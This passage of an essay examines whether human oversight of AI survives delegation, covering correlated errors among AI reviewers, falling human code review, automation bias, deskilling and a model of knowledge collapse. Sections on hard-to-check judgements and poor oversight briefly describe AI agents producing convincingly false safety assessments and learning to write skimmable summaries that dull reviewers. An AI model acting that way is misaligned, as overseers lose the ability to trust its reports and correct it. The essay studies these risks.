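Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation among nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the errors of the pump maker's two reviewers were this correlated, about 45 of the 1,000 faulty orders would get past both, more than four times as many as if their errors were independent.

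Adding more reviewers hardly helps. Kohli estimates that k correlated judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Judging ambiguous sentences is very unlike checking steel orders, though, so the correlation could be quite different in the pump maker's case.

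AI systems may become less reliable checks on each other as they improve, because their mistakes may become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

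Having a different model review the work can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 43 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 57 percent. But two reviews by the different model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

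Some blind spots come from how people set up the review, and one of these is easy to fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that standard templates for AI judges have no place for the instructions and policies the judged system was supposed to follow. If nobody tells the pump maker's reviewer that suppliers need a safety certificate, it can't detect a missing one.

Catalini and colleagues show how shared blind spots could mislead a whole economy. In their model, AI review costs ξ / K_C, where ξ is a constant and K_C is computing power, so review gets cheaper as computing power grows. In the earlier example, paying a person to check a pump design cost 150, and the firm would pay at most 100. If AI can do the check for 60, the design appears to move from the "runaway risk zone" to the "safe industrial zone". But if the reviewer misses the same faults as the designer, the pump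 is no safer than before. The firm would record more of its work as verified while the real risk stayed the same or grew.

### Judgements that are hard to check

Independent reviewers would still struggle with questions on which human judgement is unreliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make later, more powerful AI safe. The paper distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to supervise, but others are hard because people's judgements are wrong in systematic ways. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light waves, until experiments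 and a new theory changed their minds.

Deciding whether an AI system is safe involves many such tasks. Researchers can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they run indirect tests and judge how much these prove. Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents could produce a convincing but false safety assessment without intending to deceive. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

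Correlated errors are also a problem when combining the evidence. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10 percent if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. AI agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no good way to account for this.

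Their argument is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. In most fields, later experience exposes errors that reviewers missed, and people correct them. If an AI agent and its reviewer both overrate a new seal, the first leaks will reveal the mistake, and the pump maker can replace the rest. The company can't move a badly placed factory as easily, and there may be no second chance after someone releases a dangerous AI system.

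When an AI system reviews work, someone or something must also check the reviewer. In Lean, the series of checks can end with a small program that has itself been proved correct. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that in fields where errors have serious consequences, the checks have to end with a person, because a person is accountable for the result. It also notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults. If the pump maker's AI systems improve until only one order in 10,000 is wrong, the manager who does the final check will have far fewer mistakes to find but may be more likely to miss each one.

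## Does competition in fact take people out of decisions?

A manager can make the final check on an AI system's work only if the firm still employs her to do it. The four views differ on whether firms will keep employing people for this.

If competition drives delegation, we would expect firms to stop having people make decisions, and then to stop having people check the AI's decisions. This should happen soonest where delay loses business to rivals. If businesses have their own reasons to keep control, we would expect them to monitor AI more as they delegate more to it. The model of Catalini and colleagues predicts that AI's output will grow beyond what people can check, even in a firm without rivals. If AI can do the checking, human review should shrink without more mistakes getting through.

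### The race for speed in securities trading

Traders handed decisions to machines long before AI agents existed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured how fast those machines had to be. They studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the same index of large American companies. When one price moved before the other, a trader could buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011.

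Competition kept raising the speed traders needed to profit, but the typical profit per trade hardly changed over those years. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

A firm that stopped spending on speed while its rivals continued could not stay in the same business. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them has a standing offer to sell at $100 when news arrives that makes the share worth $101. It tries to cancel the offer while the other nine try to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. If it is slower than the others, it never cancels in time. Budish and colleagues describe the spending on speed as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that boards face over their check-ins.

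People were too slow for these trades even in 2005, since a person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light. A firm that held each trade for approval would have missed every opportunity. The measurements therefore show why a firm could not bring people back, but they don't capture the moment when competition removed them.

The race also depended on how exchanges worked. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and auction them at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so that being a few milliseconds faster would rarely matter. This would remove most of the reason to buy faster cables, but it would not return individual trades to people, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to decide on one.

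People still decided which markets to enter, what strategies the trading programs followed, how much money the programs could risk and when to switch them off. But in the "flash crash" of 2010, prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, which left people little time to intervene. A pension fund that planned to hold its shares for ten years could still take a week to choose them.

Trading is therefore strong evidence that competition can keep people out of decisions where a fraction of a second determines who wins. Few of the pump maker's purchases depend on such speed. In an ordinary week, its steel costs the same whether the buyer approves the order at nine or at noon. But during a shortage, a rival's agent might buy the last seals while the pump maker's order waits for approval.

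### How much freedom people give AI agents

Software developers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, and much of the data on delegation comes from them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including many with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

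Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that approval is only one of many forms of control.

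Interruptions are a rough measure of oversight, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32 percent of cases, and interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in only about three turns in a hundred. The rise in automatic approval may also be partly because people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

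The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping when a better model appeared, which suggests that better AI was not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces every firm to delegate as much as AI can manage, though the pressure may not have had time to take effect.

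Businesses can also build Claude into their own software, where people appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the agents' actions, and only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argues that human oversight is more valuable on complex tasks because Claude struggles most with those. If McCrory is right, people were less involved in the tasks where their oversight was more valuable. One likely reason is that approving each step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them. The percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the actions. Some of these firms may also check the finished work in ways that Anthropic cannot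 observe.

The people who delegate most are often those who know most about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A message from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, while one from an expert set off twelve. Strong evidence of success, such as passing tests, was also more common when users knew the subject, appearing in 28 to 33 percent of sessions run by people with at least intermediate knowledge, compared with 15 percent of novices' sessions.

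So a user can leave most of the decisions to an agent and still understand the task well. But a person gave instructions in all of these sessions. Agents that run without a person instructing them make up a substantial share of use, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions in those cases.

Anthropic also sorts use into automated, where a person hands over a task with little further input, and collaborative, where the person and the AI work on it together. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (September 2025) reported that 77 percent of companies' use through their own software was automated. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported that in conversations with Claude that November, 52 percent of use was collaborative and 45 percent automated, and that the automated share had been higher in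 earlier periods. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that use through companies' own software was still mostly automated.

These figures don't show a steady rise in automation, and they don't quite measure delegation. If the pump maker's buyer asks an AI to translate a contract and reads the translation before signing, her request counts as automated, but she still makes the decision.

Agents now produce most of the AI-generated text inside large companies, though not necessarily most of the decisions. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, cites OpenAI's figure that agents accounted for 64 percent of the output of its business products in June 2026. Agents write far more per task than chatbots do, so their share of tasks is probably smaller. Bolling also cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to use agents within two years,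 but only one in five had mature arrangements for governing them.

Anthropic may be an example of what happens when agents outnumber people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

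This is the bottleneck that Growiec and Prettner describe, but the company has not simply removed the people. Employees have turned to building tools that make the agents' work visible and to monitoring the agents, as the business-reasons view would predict. Other companies may respond differently, because Anthropic sells these agents and knows them unusually well.

### Code that nobody reads

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

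Because the company also had more people writing code, the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that a human reviewer commented on also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half.

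The table applies these percentages to every 100 changes the company made before the order. The results are approximate.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Human oversight at the company increased if measured by the reviewers' workload, but decreased if measured by the share of changes they reviewed.

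The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also supports the view that AI can take over much of the checking. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a hidden security weakness or code that will be hard to modify in three years may not show up in this measure.

The company's target did not measure the loss of human review either, because it counted every adopted change equally, whether or not anyone had read it. Christiano's worry about measurable stand-ins for what people want applies here, even though the developers do not seem to have cheated. Their changes became larger and included more new features and bug fixes.

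The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other firms may gain less. It is also unclear how much of the doubling came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with others in the same months, they attributed a rise of about 1.5-fold to adoption. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once and might have come from better AI or from something else.

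Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for the others. Comments on the others may have fallen because reviewers had less time for everything, or because some of those changes involved AI that left no trace.

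Adding an AI reviewer does not always reduce the work people do. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that adopted an AI reviewer. Afterward, the projects' maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and made about 14 percent more comments on each. Programs also submitted more and larger changes. Making review easier can therefore lead to more submissions, some of which people still have to review.

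More code does not necessarily mean more software for customers. He and colleagues point out that the number of changes does not measure how much the added code accomplishes. A firm that sees its rival double its code may therefore think it has fallen far behind, even though the rival may have gained much less in products and perhaps nothing in customers. But if human review, testing and planning limit how much code a firm can turn into products, it has a reason to delegate those as well.

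### Does a human check make decisions worse?

So far, the main drawback of having a person check an AI's decisions has been the time it takes. If the check also makes decisions less accurate, a firm has a reason to drop it even when speed doesn't matter.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

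These experiments used much weaker AI than firms have now, and newer evidence is less encouraging even for creative work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent. Each designer could test the game and ask for changes in three rounds. For comparison, an AI model gave the same agent a single set of instructions and never tested the result. On average, other participants were willing to pay 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play amateur designers' games. Professionals from creative industries did better than the amateurs, but their games still sold for less than the AI's.

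The designers did not expect this. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that buyers would pay 9 cents more for their own game than for the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. A firm that relies on its staff to judge where they add value may therefore keep them on the wrong tasks.

Buyers did not pay extra for human involvement either. The AI's games kept their advantage when buyers learned who had designed each one. If this held across the economy, a firm that kept people in charge could not recover the cost from customers who simply prefer human work. But a bad pump can flood a factory, which is much worse than a minute wasted on a bad game, so an industrial customer might well pay to have an engineer approve the pump. The people in this experiment were also directing the AI, not deciding whether to accept its finished work.

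The gap between AI and people is larger in medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* compared the company's diagnostic system with general physicians on simulated cases where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, against 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

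(1 − p) × a − p × b

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 100 patients and gets 20 wrong. A physician who corrected 30 percent of those errors would gain six right answers. If she also overruled 7.5 percent of the 80 right answers, she would lose six and leave accuracy unchanged. If she overruled 10 percent, accuracy would fall from 80 to 78 percent. The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for her to improve on it. If it were right 95 percent of the time and she still corrected 30 percent of its errors, she would lower accuracy by overruling more than about 1.6 percent of its right answers.

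A human check can therefore become a handicap even when the reviewer catches a good share of the mistakes. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, though. The pump maker loses some time if its buyer rejects eight good orders for boxes, but she is still worth employing if she also stops one €3 million order for the wrong alloy. Firms would do best to use people where mistakes are expensive and people know something the AI does not, which is a much narrower role than approving everything.

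### What managers say about human review

Managers in Germany still say they want people to check AI's work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm needed more capacity for entry-level work. Some, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and others read about tasks that required judgement, such as handling complicated customer enquiries. The managers then rated how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important).

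Managers rated human review at 4.32 on average even for standardised tasks, and about 0.15 higher for complex ones. The difference is small partly because the rating for standardised tasks was already close to the top of the scale. Managers whose firms used more kinds of AI rated human review slightly higher, so familiarity with AI does not seem to have made managers careless.

The complexity of the work mattered more for hiring. On a similar scale, the managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee averaged 3.2 for standardised tasks and was about half a point lower for complex ones. About 31 percent expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years, while about 5 percent expected an increase.

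The survey is evidence that managers want to keep people in charge of checking, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so. A manager might rate human review 5 out of 5 and still accept less of it when the alternative is a backlog of 200 orders. The software company's leaders may also have valued human review even as its share fell. A stronger test would be to ask managers how many extra days or euros they would accept for a human check, and then look at what they paid for.

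### Competition and other reasons to delegate

Even where people have clearly handed decisions to AI, competition may not be the cause. A pump maker without rivals would still want to spend less on purchasing. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Companies could be hiring less to cut costs or because they fear rivals, so lower hiring is not evidence that competition is responsible.

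Convenience explains some of the evidence better than competition does. Claude Code users gradually use automatic approval more as they gain experience, whatever their competitors are doing. Some users are working on hobby projects and have no competitors. "Approval fatigue" would affect a monopolist's staff as much as anyone else's.

A product's design can affect how much people delegate more than the difficulty of the task does. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much of the decision-making people left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products, and about two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. A typical chat or office session that produced a blog post involved 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session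 that did so contained one human message. A gap remained even when the same model did the work. Someone who switches to Claude Code may therefore delegate more without deciding to.

Open-source software, which developers share freely and often write as volunteers, is a useful comparison because many of its projects have no customers to lose. Yet *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own any of the code made about two thirds of these requests, and their work was approved faster and with less scrutiny than that of core members. Firms pay for some open-source work, so competition may still play a part, but review can be thin without commercial competition.

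Fashion is harder to separate from competition. He et al. note that the online retail platform Shopify made it "a fundamental expectation" that all employees use AI effectively, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt AI tools. Executives may require this because they have seen evidence that AI helps, because investors expect it, or because other executives have done the same. If a company would lose capital by appearing behind the times, fashion itself creates competitive pressure to adopt AI, even when AI brings little benefit.

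Orders from management may also achieve less than they seem to. At the company that wanted to double its output, the number of changes barely moved after the order. The number per developer rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. The order may have encouraged people to try the tools, but most of the gain came later.

To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare similar firms whose rivals adopted AI at different times, and see whether firms whose rivals adopted it earlier gave up more human checks. None of these studies of AI agents does this. They show people leaving more of the work to AI and reviewing a smaller share of it, but they don't measure how much business a firm would lose by refusing to do the same. In trading, the loss from waiting is clear, because an opportunity that lasts 7 milliseconds is gone before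 a person can approve the trade.

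## Do people who delegate keep the ability to judge?

When a decision can wait for a person's approval, that approval protects the firm only if the person can still tell a good decision from a bad one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation could take that ability away. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automated these systems partly because they considered operators unreliable, but they left operators the tasks that could not be automated, including taking over when the automation failed. As the automation improves, operators get less practice at controlling the system themselves, even though they may suddenly have to do so.

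### Skill, attention and awareness

Bainbridge argued that years of watching an automatic controller can turn an experienced operator back into a novice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet when operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need more skill than the normal work required.

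Later research on pilots supports part of this. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The pump maker's buyer depends almost entirely on the kinds of skills that weakened.

Attention is a separate problem. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

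Someone who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Suppose the pump maker's agent has run purchasing for a year and then orders the wrong alloy. Before the buyer can safely change anything, she has to find out which suppliers the agent dropped, what stock it was relying on, and which deliveries are on the way.

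These losses may stay hidden for years. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. She also noted that a firm installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Even a practiced operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and Christiano expects people to end up in the same position.

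### Several jobs at once

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, but they do not test any of the remedies they propose. They point out that the user of an agent has several jobs at once. A buyer who uses one to order steel, for example, must grant it permissions, check its choices, judge whether its next step is safe and foresee what might follow. She must do this with more material than she can read and a stream of requests that wears down her attention.

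People who delegate may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

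An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a small study of ten breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. A buyer who relies on an agent to flag unusual orders might likewise look less closely at the orders it doesn't flag.

Poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including whether they approve of an output. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 orders are flawed. An alert buyer rejects eight of the flawed orders and approves the other 92, while a tired buyer rejects two and approves 98. The agent gets a higher approval rate from the tired buyer for the same orders. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents trained on such approvals may learn to write confident summaries and plans that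 are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less alert. They do not show that this feedback loop has happened.

### Do experienced people lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after.

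The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. A Norwegian trial reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

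The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish fall, to a rise to about 31 percent. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Such a recovery would not help an overseer, who has to judge while the AI is in use.

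Even a lasting loss of skill does not necessarily do harm. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. AI support also reduced their reading work by 44 percent. If years of AI support lowered their unaided detection rate to 4.0 per 1,000, women would still be better off on average than if AI had never been introduced, unless it was out of service more than 58 percent of the time.

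This calculation covers a skill that people need only when the AI is absent, but they need the skill of catching the AI's mistakes whenever it is working. The pump maker loses little if its buyer forgets how to calculate freight charges by hand, but if she forgets which alloys crack in seawater, she can no longer stop the agent from ordering one.

### People who learn with AI

Beginners who delegate may never acquire the ability to judge AI's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers were asked to complete two tasks with a software library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The gap was widest on questions about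 finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI's work needs most. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to make a large difference to how much they understood. Four programmers who had it write all the code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups were small. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been better or more motivated programmers.

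Larger experiments found a smaller loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, gave some of them an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for those who had not. This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the practice phase, which AI could help weak participants pass. When they instead screened people with a test before the practice phase, the gap shrank to 71 percent versus 77 percent, with 585 people in the analysis.

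In that second experiment, 61 percent of AI users mostly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. These groups were also self-selected, though they had done about equally well on the earlier test. The session took only around 15 minutes. People who lose an assistant without warning may also be annoyed or distracted, as well as out of practice.

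Studies over longer periods give less certain evidence about causes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months, which estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their marks in closed-book exams. It also cites an experiment in which people benefited from AI help and showed no later loss of skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. This may be because strong programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to practise less.

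At work, beginners also learn from senior colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study of junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked seniors how to implement something, because AI had already told them. They still asked about business rules and overall system design. Most also thought they learned less deeply than they would have through reading and trial and error.

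So a firm can lose future experts even if it keeps hiring juniors. Many managers in Rost and Stephany's German survey also expected to hire fewer juniors. But these are only expectations, and hiring also depends on interest rates and demand. To find out whether hiring fewer juniors now leads to worse checking later, researchers would have to follow people who were hired and people who were not for a decade or more.

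### Senior overseers over many years

Oversight of AI agents would mostly depend on experts who spend years reviewing the agents' work, and none of these studies tested such people. The programmers and the people solving fraction problems were learning or practising for less than an hour. The doctors were experienced, but they still did the examination themselves with AI as an aid, which gives much more practice than approving an agent's finished orders.

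Most of the studies also measure how well people do a task alone, rather than how well they spot a machine's mistakes. A buyer might become slower at choosing suppliers herself but better at spotting a particular agent's usual errors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in the data: experiments can measure whether people gain skill only on a small scale, and AI companies' usage records, which cover huge numbers of people, don't show what they learn.

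### What each person gains and the group loses

Relying on AI can be the right choice for each person even if everyone is worse off when all do it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how seals behave in seawater, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as why a seal failed at a certain customer's plant, concerns one case. An engineer who investigates that failure solves the customer's problem and learns a little about seals in general, which other engineers can use. She is rewarded only for solving the problem. If an AI agent tells her which seal to fit, she saves the effort and the customer is just as happy, but nobody learns anything about seals from the case.

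Each person's payoff is:

U = Δ_G × G(X) + Δ_X × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

X is how precisely the community knows the general facts, and Y is how precisely the person knows her own case. Y rises with her effort, e, and with the accuracy of the AI. The function G turns precision into the chance of being right. Δ_G is the value of general knowledge alone, Δ_X is the extra value of having both kinds of knowledge, and the last term is the cost of effort. Because G(X) multiplies G(Y), even perfect advice about her own case is worthless if nobody has any general knowledge.

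General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it:

X_next = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + L))

L is what the community learns in one period, and Σ² measures how much the world changes. If Σ² is 0.1 and L is 5, general knowledge, X, stays at 5. If people then put in half the effort, L falls to 2.5 and X falls towards 3.9. Effort also brings less benefit when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people reduce it again. If L falls to 2, X falls towards about 3.6.

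Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for effort. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 percent fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about a third. If people respond less strongly than this, more accurate AI lowers general knowledge to a new stable level. If they respond more strongly, general knowledge dwindles to nothing if it is below a tipping point, and when AI is accurate enough, this happens from any starting point. Welfare in the model rises with the accuracy of AI up to a point and then falls.

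Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured how much AI changes the effort people make. People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems that add to general knowledge. The best evidence for the mechanism is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But some of the reasoning once posted there may have moved to private chats and company records.

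The basic model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has advanced science by helping researchers design new proteins. In an extension where AI does generate some general knowledge, part of that knowledge survives even if people stop learning. The model also fits AI that gives advice better than AI that acts. If an AI agent knows enough metallurgy to buy steel by itself, the pump maker gets good steel even when nobody at the firm understands metals. The firm would need that understanding mainly to check the agent.

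Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model replaces each generation all at once, so no older people remain to teach the young, and argues that including them would change the central results about stability. Older people would probably slow the decline, since a retired buyer can still explain why a certain mill's steel cracks. But Bainbridge's former manual operators were such people, and their skills helped to hide the problem.

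*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, describes a drastic remedy. AI agents would be banned temporarily while people rebuild general knowledge, and then the agents' accuracy would be capped permanently. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. They prefer better ways of pooling what people learn, which always raises welfare in the model. For instance, the pump maker could publish what it learns from each failed seal, if its rivals did the same.

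### Keeping people in practice

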